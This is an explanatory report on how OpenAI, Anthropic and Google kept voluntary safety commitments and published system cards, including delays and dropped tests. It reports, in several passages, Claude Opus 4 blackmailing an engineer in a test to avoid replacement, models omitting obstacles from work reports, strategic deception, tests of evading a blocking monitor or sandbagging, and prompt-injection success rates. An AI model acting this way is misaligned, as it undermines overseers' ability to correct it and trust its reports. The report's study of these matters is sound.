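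The nonprofit Midas Project published a Seoul Commitment Tracker as the deadline for frameworks passed in February 2025. Its press release, reposted in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), reports that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one component of the promise. This test is strict because a company that left one element out of its framework fails it, as does a company that published nothing. METR's index applies a looser test, recording only whether a framework exists. By March 2025, ten of the sixteen companies had published one, if xAI's draft counts.

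*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so every company had room to improve even if comparison with nuclear power is too harsh on a young industry. Stelling and colleagues also found that commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

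### Did the promises change what companies published?

The White House seems mostly to have written down what the leading companies were already doing, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had all published safety documents before they signed. Its list of risks for red-teaming, which includes weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias, also closely resembles the contents of OpenAI's GPT-4 card from four months earlier. Wang and colleagues credited only these four companies and Amazon with reporting safety evaluations. So at most one of the sixteen signatories, Amazon, had started reporting such tests since signing, and it might have done so anyway.

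After companies signed, their reporting improved in some ways and worsened in others. Anthropic's cards became more informative about dangerous capabilities, most clearly with Claude 3 in March 2024, but its own Responsible Scaling Policy explains this at least as well as the White House promise does. OpenAI and Google had both published reports on launch day before they promised anything, but they became slower afterward, so the promises were evidently not enough to keep them punctual. OpenAI published its GPT-4o card months after the model, and Google was late with its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led British lawmakers to accuse it of breaking the Seoul commitments.

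Signatories are harder to compare with other companies, because no study has scored both groups' reports before and after 2023. The scores by date of signing can't replace such a study, because the July signatories include most of the largest developers, which had more staff to write documentation and stronger reasons to do so. Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' existing practices already fitted the commitments better.

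Some later evidence suggests that signing made little difference to a company's general conduct. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the July 2026 AI Safety Index, in which reviewers for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grade developers. xAI and Mistral, which signed at Seoul, received failing grades, and so did DeepSeek, which signed neither text. The index covers much more than published reports, so it is only rough evidence on this point. xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, fourteen months after Seoul.

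The promises had a clearer effect on safety frameworks. METR (2025) counted nine frameworks published since its earlier analysis, which had covered those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven of the nine came from companies that had signed at Seoul in May 2024: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Some of them might have written frameworks without the summit, but probably not so many within a year. The Seoul text named a particular document and a date, while the promises about reports named neither. This probably explains much of the difference, and it supports Wang and colleagues' recommendation that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

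The promises also gave critics specific wording to cite that companies had agreed to. Before July 2023, critics could say only that a missing card was bad practice. Wang and colleagues turned the promises into a scoring system, the Midas Project built a tracker from the Seoul text, and the lawmakers who wrote to Google based their complaint on it. Such pressure works only on companies that care about the criticism, and vague wording makes the criticism easy to answer. But it requires no regulator and little money, and it was most of the leverage outsiders had until binding laws arrived.

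Both arguments can be right, because they concern different periods. The promises probably caused few of the cards that companies published in 2023 and 2024. They mattered more in 2025, when some developers fell short of their own earlier practice and critics could show that those developers had also promised to follow it.

### Do the promises still have any force in late 2026?

Wang and colleagues note that after President Biden left office, the government rescinded his executive order on AI but did not undo the White House commitments. In early 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed them from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company still followed the commitments (People of Color in Tech, 2025). In the July 2026 version of its page on voluntary commitments, Anthropic links its system cards to the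 Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and a separate Seoul business pledge, but that entry doesn't mention the 2023 White House commitments.

The commitments may also have expired. The companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and California's SB 53 has required reports on new frontier models since January 2026. The White House didn't say whether a state law would count, or who would decide. If it does, a developer covered by SB 53 could argue that its promise has lapsed, including any parts that go beyond the law. The White House presented the commitments from the start as a first step towards binding rules. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, made the same point three days after the first signing, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial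 Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The Seoul commitments have no end date, but companies have retreated from the most demanding part. According to Axios, reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached specified danger thresholds. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish the changes and their reasons. This permission probably doesn't cover the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below the thresholds, since that promise would mean little if a company could drop it once it became inconvenient.

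The Hiroshima code is the most active of the three. The OECD published 25 reports under it in 2025 and 35 in 2026 by 19 November, though most of the new participants are not frontier developers.

The law now gives these promises their greatest force. Stelling and colleagues point out that the EU and California both build safety frameworks into their rules, and that California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework. Anthropic has responded by separating its legal obligations from its voluntary commitments. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's SB 53 and other legal requirements, and it describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy.

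## How well have OpenAI and Anthropic kept to the practice?

OpenAI released GPT-4o, deep research and GPT-4.1 between May 2024 and April 2025 without having their system cards ready. It published the GPT-4o card 87 days after release and the deep research card 23 days after release, and it never published one for GPT-4.1. Anthropic published cards on release day for Claude 3, Claude 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, but it documented some releases in between only with addenda. By mid-2026 OpenAI was also publishing its cards on time, even for models that only selected customers could use.

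| OpenAI release | First available | Card | Delay | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | None given in the card |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Only Pro subscribers had access |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 days | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | "Not a frontier model" |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | – | Apparently, same underlying model as GPT-5.4 Thinking |
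| GPT-5.6, limited preview | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 0 days | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 days | – |

### GPT-4o

The *GPT-4o System Card* cites OpenAI's commitments to the White House as a reason for publishing, but it doesn't explain why it came out almost three months after the model's launch in May. The most likely cause is GPT-4o's ability to listen and speak, which OpenAI released only at the end of July, to a small group of users. More than 100 outside red-teamers tested the model in four phases between early March and late June, so some of their work came after the launch.

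Much of the card is about speech, which OpenAI had to devise new tests for. OpenAI checked whether the model would imitate a user's voice without permission, identify a speaker from a recording, or guess at traits such as intelligence from the way someone talked. It also turned existing written tests into audio with a text-to-speech program, and acknowledged that synthetic voices may not represent how real users speak.

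People had been using text and images since May, so voice doesn't explain the delay for those features. OpenAI writes in footnotes that most of its tests under the Preparedness Framework concerned text and images, and that it found no new risks from either beyond those in its earlier GPT-4 cards. It could have published a shorter card on those features at launch and added the voice results in August.

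Zach Stein-Perlman, in a post also called *GPT-4o System Card*, pointed out that METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had tested the model after deployment. OpenAI's rule at the time allowed it to deploy only models with a risk rating of "medium" or below. For 87 days after deployment, outsiders had no published scorecard to check whether GPT-4o had met that rule.

### Deep research

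Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a long report. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI said in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it had rated the model as medium risk and would publish a system card when it widened access from Pro subscribers ($200 a month) to Plus subscribers ($20 a month). It kept that promise, publishing the card on the day Plus users got the feature (Willison, *Deep research System Card*, 2025).

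According to *We're in Deep Research*, a blog post from the same month, OpenAI believed it had to share safety information only once a model reached Plus users, free users or developers using its API (the interface through which programmers build on a model). It tested models before even a limited release, but did not think a Pro-only release obliged it to publish the results.

This is a weak distinction, because anyone willing to pay $200 a month could use the feature. The price limited the number of users, and so the risk of accidental harm, but it would hardly deter someone planning a serious crime. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, agreed that staged releases were useful but objected that this didn't mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month".

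OpenAI also had at least some results it could have published at the Pro launch on 2 February. According to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company tested the model before that launch and did further probing before the wider release.

The card's findings would have been useful to Pro users. Deep research reads whatever it finds online, including pages where an attacker has hidden instructions, and OpenAI introduced a test of this danger in the card. Before OpenAI added its protections, text-based attacks succeeded in about 1.5% to 4% of attempts. Afterwards, the rate was 0.51% for one type of attack and zero for the others. OpenAI warned that real attacks would probably be more advanced. It also tested whether the model would compile private information about individuals, a danger that grows when a model can combine information from many websites.

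OpenAI (2025) published a card for GPT-4.5 on release day, two days after the deep research card, although it called the release a "research preview". Publishing the card then was consistent with OpenAI's rule, because both API developers and Pro users got GPT-4.5 immediately.

### GPT-4.1 and the "not a frontier model" argument

OpenAI departed from that rule within seven weeks. It released GPT-4.1 to API developers on 14 April 2025 without a card, and a spokesperson said there would not be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). In February, API access had been enough to require a card. Thirty days later, OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and a smaller version to free users (TechCrunch, 2025), but still did not publish a card.

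In May, TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported a fuller defence from Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems. He argued that GPT-4.1 added no new kinds of input or output and was less intelligent than o3, which by then had a system card. On this view, tests of a stronger model already show the worst that a weaker one could do.

That is a reasonable argument about dangerous capabilities. If o3 can't give serious help with a biological weapon, a less capable model from the same company probably can't either. The July 2023 White House commitments also give OpenAI some defense, because they apply only to models more powerful than the industry frontier. But GPT-4.1 was a substantial update. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that it scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on a software engineering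 benchmark, and OpenAI says on its launch page that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

The argument fails for safety behavior, which doesn't follow from capability. A weaker model can be easier to misuse than a stronger one if its developer trained it differently. SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming services, tested GPT-4.1 and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding problems, and its result doesn't replace a full evaluation. But a system card should report this kind of change between versions, and OpenAI had published no figures at launch that could confirm or rebut the result.

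In May OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with regularly updated results on hallucinations, harmful content and jailbreaks. *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, from Tom's Guide, quotes the company as saying that system cards describe safety at launch, while the hub lets it share results on an ongoing basis. The hub made models easier to compare, but readers can't tell from scores on a few standard tests why OpenAI judged a release acceptable.

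### The GPT-5 series and its Pro versions

OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 covers a family of models, including small, fast ones that are not frontier models. One of them, gpt-5-thinking-pro, is the ordinary thinking model with a setting that uses more computing power to work on a problem in parallel. OpenAI did not repeat most of its safety tests with this setting, saying that results for the ordinary version were "strong proxies".

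OpenAI made an exception for biology and tested the Pro version separately, because the ordinary version was close to the High threshold and OpenAI recognised that parallel computing could improve performance. OpenAI thereby conceded that the same trained model can be more dangerous in one product than in another.

The setting may work by making several attempts and choosing the best, which is a common guess about how Pro versions operate. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 20% success rate would then produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts about 83% of the time. The real gain is smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar ways and the system won't always choose the best answer.

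OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without publishing safety tests of either. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only the Thinking version. Parv Mahajan and a co-author noticed the omission by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to test GPT-5.2 Thinking. In *the current sota model was released without safety evals* (2026), they report that the Pro version did considerably better. They estimated that for at least two months, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had been the best available model for some biological tasks with dangerous uses.

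After publication, readers pointed out that OpenAI had explained its approach in earlier cases. For example, it had said that the o3 card contained full safety details for o3-pro because both used the same underlying model. Mahajan and his co-author corrected their post but kept their recommendation that outsiders test such systems soon after release. Brundage had already objected to the o3-pro decision, arguing that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters.

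OpenAI had a clearer policy by the time it published the GPT-5.5 card in spring 2026. It still generally treated the ordinary version's results as proxies for Pro's, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards required. This is better than saying nothing, though readers have to trust OpenAI's judgement about which tests to repeat. OpenAI also published a separate card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster version for everyday use.

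### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 very differently from deep research. At the US government's request, it first released the models in a limited preview, and it published a card for that preview on 26 June 2026. The full card followed on 9 July. In August, OpenAI published an update on GPT-5.6 that included the company's first dedicated tests of how its models treat users under 18. It ran the safety tests in that update at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and the capability tests at the highest.

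Before it published a system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, the highest threshold in its framework, for cyberattacks. It later promised a card at launch, and it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Selected organisations got the model that day, but ordinary subscribers had to wait, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By the reasoning OpenAI used for deep research, it could have delayed the card until those subscribers got access.

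The GPT-6 Astra card introduced a group of tests on whether a model respects restrictions. In one, a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe, and testers see whether Astra stops, looks for a safer method or tries to get around the block. OpenAI built that test after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on it. Another test places a tempting shortcut near a very hard hacking problem. OpenAI developed it after an incident involving Hugging Face in which similar problems were central. The card also includes early tests of whether agents working for different people contact one another without permission.

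OpenAI revised the card three times in its first month. On 9 September it added warnings about the limits of the new alignment tests, including that a model with no failures in them may still be unreliable in other settings. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded, saying this would reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark and added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added an appendix on dots, its always-on personal agents.

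Addenda have made OpenAI's coverage broader but harder to follow. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards for GPT-6 Cyber, an image generator and a classifier that detects child abuse images. It also lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, and separate updates for Luna and Sol. Someone who wants to know how OpenAI tested one of these models may need to read two or three documents and work out which results still apply.

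In November 2026 OpenAI published a joint system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card's main findings include unfavourable results: resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, which led OpenAI to adjust when the models refuse, and both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

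### What OpenAI has stopped reporting

The largest omission came from a change in the framework. The deep research card covers four categories of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, less than two months later, OpenAI applied a new version of the framework with only three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The new version dropped persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had received its highest rating. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules instead. The new version also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the tracked categories.

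The online version of the deep research card obscures this change. Its text still names the four old categories, but a table near the beginning lists the three new ones, which OpenAI had not yet adopted when it published the card. Someone probably inserted the wrong table when moving the card to the new site. A researcher who relied on the table would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had tested deep research under the new categories.

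OpenAI has dropped other tests because its recent models score close to the maximum. The GPT-6 Astra card no longer includes two tests of hidden instructions, one on connected services and one on search and function calls. Dropping them is reasonable, because a test that every model passes can't show which is safer, but it means readers can't follow the results from one model to the next. OpenAI also warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores in older and newer cards, because it changes its tests, graders and policies over time. The best comparisons are therefore within a single card, and OpenAI chooses which older models to include.

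### Anthropic from Claude 3 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic has had fewer gaps, but it also published short documents for important models in 2024. It covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an addendum shorter than the original Claude 3 card, even though the model outperformed Claude 3 Opus on most benchmarks and was Anthropic's strongest at the time.

The card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, added tests of whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reaches an answer. The Claude 4 card was a much bigger change. Anthropic published it on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and its length of about 120 pages included the first long assessments of alignment and model welfare. It also included findings that a company might have preferred to keep private, such as that Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being replaced,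 and that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model.

Anthropic expanded these parts in later cards. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, it examined the model's internal activity for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. Cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in 2026, then a joint card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and then one for Opus 5.5. The part on catastrophic risk grew from about three pages in the Claude 3 card to 31 in the joint card.

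Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.1 even though the model isn't public, which is valuable because outsiders can't test the model themselves. The joint card also lets Anthropic report what the underlying model can do before Fable's additional safeguards take effect.

Anthropic has also narrowed or replaced some tests. The main weapons thresholds in its Claude 4 card covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its 2026 thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. Tests of automated AI research have largely replaced the autonomy tasks in the Claude 3 card, and Anthropic has moved away from that card's numerical pass marks. For Opus 5.5 it relied more on comparison with Mythos 5.1, so readers need both cards to check its conclusion about biological weapons. On persuasion, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, and its Mythos 5.1 card includes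 a threshold for harmful manipulation.

Anthropic now makes its full case on misalignment in its risk reports, which it publishes with some passages redacted, rather than in its system cards. This avoids repeating a long argument in every card, and it suits risks that depend on how Anthropic uses all its models internally. But a risk report can be out of date when Anthropic releases a new model. The August 2026 report predates Opus 5.5, so Anthropic has to show in that model's card that the argument still holds. Readers can only partly check this because they can't see the redacted passages.

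### When does a release need a card?

In practice, OpenAI was certain to publish a card only for a release that was new, at the frontier and widely available. Each of its exceptions in 2025 and early 2026 failed one of these conditions, and OpenAI's explanation rested on that condition each time. Deep research used a new and highly capable model, but few people had access. GPT-4.1 was new and widely available, but less capable than o3. The Pro versions were highly capable and on general sale, but they used models that already had cards. Even GPT-4o, which met all three conditions, got its card late.

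OpenAI has since abandoned most of these exceptions. It no longer postpones a card when access to a model is restricted, and did not do so for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Smaller models such as Luna and Terra now get at least an appendix or an addendum. OpenAI has kept part of the exception for products built on an existing model, which is similar to one Anthropic used for Claude 2.1 in 2023.

A better criterion would be whether the change could alter a result that matters to the release decision. OpenAI came close to applying this criterion when it tested gpt-5-thinking-pro on biology because the ordinary version was near a threshold. It would also have required testing GPT-4.1's resistance to misuse, since new training can change that whether or not the model is at the frontier. A page, rather than a 200-page card, could be enough for some updates, provided the developer states which earlier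 results it is relying on, how close they were to a threshold and why the new version shouldn't cross it.

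## Why was Google accused of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a card. It published one 22 days later, on 16 April, but left out the results of its dangerous-capability evaluations. Critics, and later 60 British lawmakers, accused it of breaking the promises it made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Google replied that the model was still a preview and had been tested before release, and that a full report would follow once it was generally available. Since then Google seems to have published the cards for most of its main models on time, but it has given far more detail about dangerous capabilities for some than for others.

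### From the release to the lawmakers' letter

Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". A week later it had not published the report, and *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) called the release an apparent violation of Google's promises. Google also didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had submitted the model to government testers in Britain or the United States. It had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Safety Institute.

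Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. That comparison is unfair if Google had finished its tests, as it said, and only the report was late. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, found the delays at Google and OpenAI "particularly disappointing" because the companies had made their promises voluntarily.

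The card did not satisfy Bankston, who called it "meager documentation" for Google's top model and a sign of companies rushing their models to market, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google told them that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google published a longer report in late June, months after releasing the full version. The gap can't have been months if "full version" means general availability. The revised card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, shows that Google was still issuing preview versions on 6 May, so the gap was about seven weeks at most. Google therefore seems to have roughly kept its promise of a technical report at general availability, though readers had waited about three months from the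 first release.

The campaign group PauseAI published the lawmakers' open letter in late August. The lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can first use a model, and to publish its safety reports on a set timetable. They also asked it to name every model's outside testers and say when the tests took place.

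### What the first card left out

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) fills six pages and part of a seventh. One page is a table of scores on twelve capability benchmarks, most of them alongside rival models' scores. The rest describes the model, its training data (in two sentences), the chips Google trained it on, its intended uses and its safety.

Google gave five safety results, all from automated tests and all as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rate at which the model broke Google's content rules fell by 3.6 percentage points for text and 4.2 for questions about images. The card doesn't give the rates themselves, so a fall of 3.6 points could mean that Google removed nearly all the violations (from 4% to 0.4%) or only a small share of them (from 30% to 26.4%). The comparison also skipped a generation, because Google described 2.5 Pro as the next step in the Gemini 2.0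 series but measured it against 1.5.

The main safety limitations Google named were that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy". Google wrote that specialist teams had attacked the model to find its flaws, but did not report what they found. It listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework without giving any results or stating that the model had stayed below the thresholds. The card has nothing on bias, and the only independent evaluators mentioned are people outside the team that developed the model. Google promised more reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", but removed that promise from the introduction when it revised the card in May.

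Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, states that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but not the critical level. Google's framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, and below each is an alert threshold meant to warn the company that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through several versions, so the one released in March may not have been the one that set off the alert. Even so, the April card gave readers no reason to suspect that the model was near any threshold. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI products, records that Google also found 2.5 Pro below its critical levels for autonomy and deceptive reasoning, reassuring results that Google could have given in a sentence.

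### Does the preview argument hold up?

Bankston saw two possible explanations for the gaps in the card. Google might have released its most powerful model before it finished testing, or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. The card supports the second explanation, because it lists the framework evaluations among the work Google did before release. Google's statement of 2 April mentions only "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which leaves some doubt about how complete the framework tests were on 25 March. Google defended itself by saying it had tested the model, but if it already had the results, as the card implies, the delay is harder to excuse because it only had to publish them.

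Calling the model a "preview" is also a weak defence, because Google had promised the White House reports on significant "public releases", with no exception for previews. Kahn and Nolan report that people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, with some limits, and that Google was making it widely available to American college students. They don't say how many people used it, but a model offered to students across a whole country is public in any ordinary sense, and someone who wanted to misuse it would have needed only one account.

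Google later wrote in its Gemini 3 Pro framework report that it runs early warning evaluations for "the first external deployment" of a new frontier model, and a preview is an external deployment. If a model must be tested by then because outsiders can use it, that is an equally good reason to show them the results.

Nolan and Kahn thought the White House commitment almost certainly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The commitment covered only models more powerful overall than the current frontier, and Google had announced that its model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". That announcement would have made it hard for Google to defend itself by arguing that the model was out of scope, although the model did trail rivals on some tests. According to Google's card, it scored 63.8% on a software engineering benchmark on which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5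 beat it on a test of factual accuracy.

Google's timing is easier to defend than the card's contents, since none of the promises sets a deadline. The April card had neither the adversarial testing results nor the discussion of bias that the White House text asked for. Google couldn't rely on the exception for dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish, because it said those results were coming, not that they were too dangerous to release. On a fair reading, Google fell short of the White House commitment until it published the longer report in June, mainly because of what the April card left out.

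The lawmakers relied on the Seoul commitments, which are vaguer about reports. Their best point concerned outside testing, because the companies had agreed at Seoul to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models. Google could answer that this requires only a general description of its process, not one for each model. But it had declined to answer a direct question in April. After the letter, a spokesperson told Nolan that the UK AI Security Institute (the Safety Institute's new name) and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google didn't say whether they had done so before 25 March.

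### Gemini 3 Pro gets a framework report

Bankston had also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only "once per model family", because a variant can behave very differently from the model it came from. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built to reason at greater length, soon showed that he was right to worry. It reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Google did document this variant, publishing the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on 1 August, four weeks before news of the lawmakers' letter.

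Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It again described the release as a preview in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, but this time it published the model card the same day. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the card as last updated on that date, so it must have been available by then. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google says it included more essential information than in earlier cards.

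The larger change was the separate framework report, also published in November. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and, as an exploratory subject, misalignment. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical level, and it gave its evidence, which it had not done in April.

The cyber results show how much Google had withheld from the earlier card. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on twelve hard challenges, each isolating one skill an attacker needs. The model solved eleven, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and passed the alert threshold. Two of the eleven solutions used unintended shortcuts, but Google counted them as successes out of caution after its experts had read the transcripts. The model solved none of a new set of thirteen challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish, and Google concluded from this that it was below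 the critical level.

Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a model has about a 10% chance of solving the challenge in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 200. Counting any success makes sense when testing for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can also try repeatedly. The score of eleven out of twelve therefore shows that the model can sometimes solve these challenges, but is little evidence of how reliably it does so. The rule also makes the score of zero on the harder set more reassuring, if Google made many attempts there.

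Google tested for manipulation in a study of 610 people recruited online. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and others read flashcards with arguments on the same topic. The chatbot influenced people more than the flashcards on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro, although 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often.

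The report also says that outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare cases, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at acting unnoticed. Google calls the testers only "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell which group made each finding. That information was part of what the lawmakers had asked for. The testers had worked on a similar earlier version of the model, and Google relied on its own tests to say that the final version was not materially more capable.

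In the report, Google found Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold for weapons, a reassuring result that partly reflects a change in the rules. Deep Think had reached that threshold in the summer, and Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of biology benchmarks. But in September Google had revised its framework to focus on the harm a model would add in the real world, where the old version looked mainly at what the model could do. The new approach may well be better, and Google is open about the change, but nobody outside the company can tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the threshold under the old framework.

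### Gemini 3.1 and 3.5 do not

Google did not publish separate framework reports for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.5 Flash. It updated their cards on 19 February and 19 May 2026 respectively, and both cards seem to have appeared with the models. Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that the full results of its evaluations are in its safety reports, but in July 2026 the page listed only one, for Gemini 3 Pro.

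The blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* says that Google ran the framework tests on 3.1 Pro but published only a brief summary. The model reached several alert thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already reached. It had improved on automated AI research and on the misalignment tests, in places impressively, but Google judged it too inconsistent to reach a critical level. Such a result needs more explanation than a clear pass, because the model may have the necessary abilities and lack only reliability, which better prompts or a few more attempts can sometimes make up for.

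A July 2026 complaint that Gemini 3.5 had no comparable safety report was therefore correct about the framework report, but the model did have some documentation. Google's list includes a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In its 30 July card for a robotics model, Google DeepMind (2026) referred readers to the 3.5 Flash card for limitations and acceptable uses.

Google has a partial justification. Its policy calls for a further risk assessment of a later version only if the model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, so a small update could reasonably rely on its predecessor's report. But the policy concerns testing, and Google did test 3.1 Pro and chose to summarise the new results.

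The cards for smaller models also refer to one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and more detail on limitations. Google had updated that earlier card three weeks before, and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed in September. Cross-references avoid repetition when models are released this quickly, but readers have to trust that nothing relevant changed between versions.

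### Gemini 4

In a post on 30 September 2026, Google announced that Gemini 4 Argon was "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Organisations that defend computer networks got it first (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Developers, businesses and consumers got it on 13 October, the date on the card.

Google returned to full reporting with Gemini 4 Argon and went well beyond what it had done for Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, is more than 90 pages long and has separate parts on how testers drew out the model's abilities, how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, and whether the model might notice that it is being tested and underperform on purpose. About 30 pages concern loss of control. There Google reports that the model is automating some parts of the company's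 AI research but has not significantly accelerated it end to end. On the day of the public release, Google also published a post on its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

Google then released Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, again only to selected cyber defenders. Google said it wanted to gather feedback and improve the model's guardrails before a wider release (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). The public release came on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Carbon was not yet on Google's list of cards when the newest card there was from 5 November, so the defenders probably had the model for at least eight days without a card. The list doesn't show whether Google published one in time for the public release.

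| Model | Public release | Card | Delay | Framework report |
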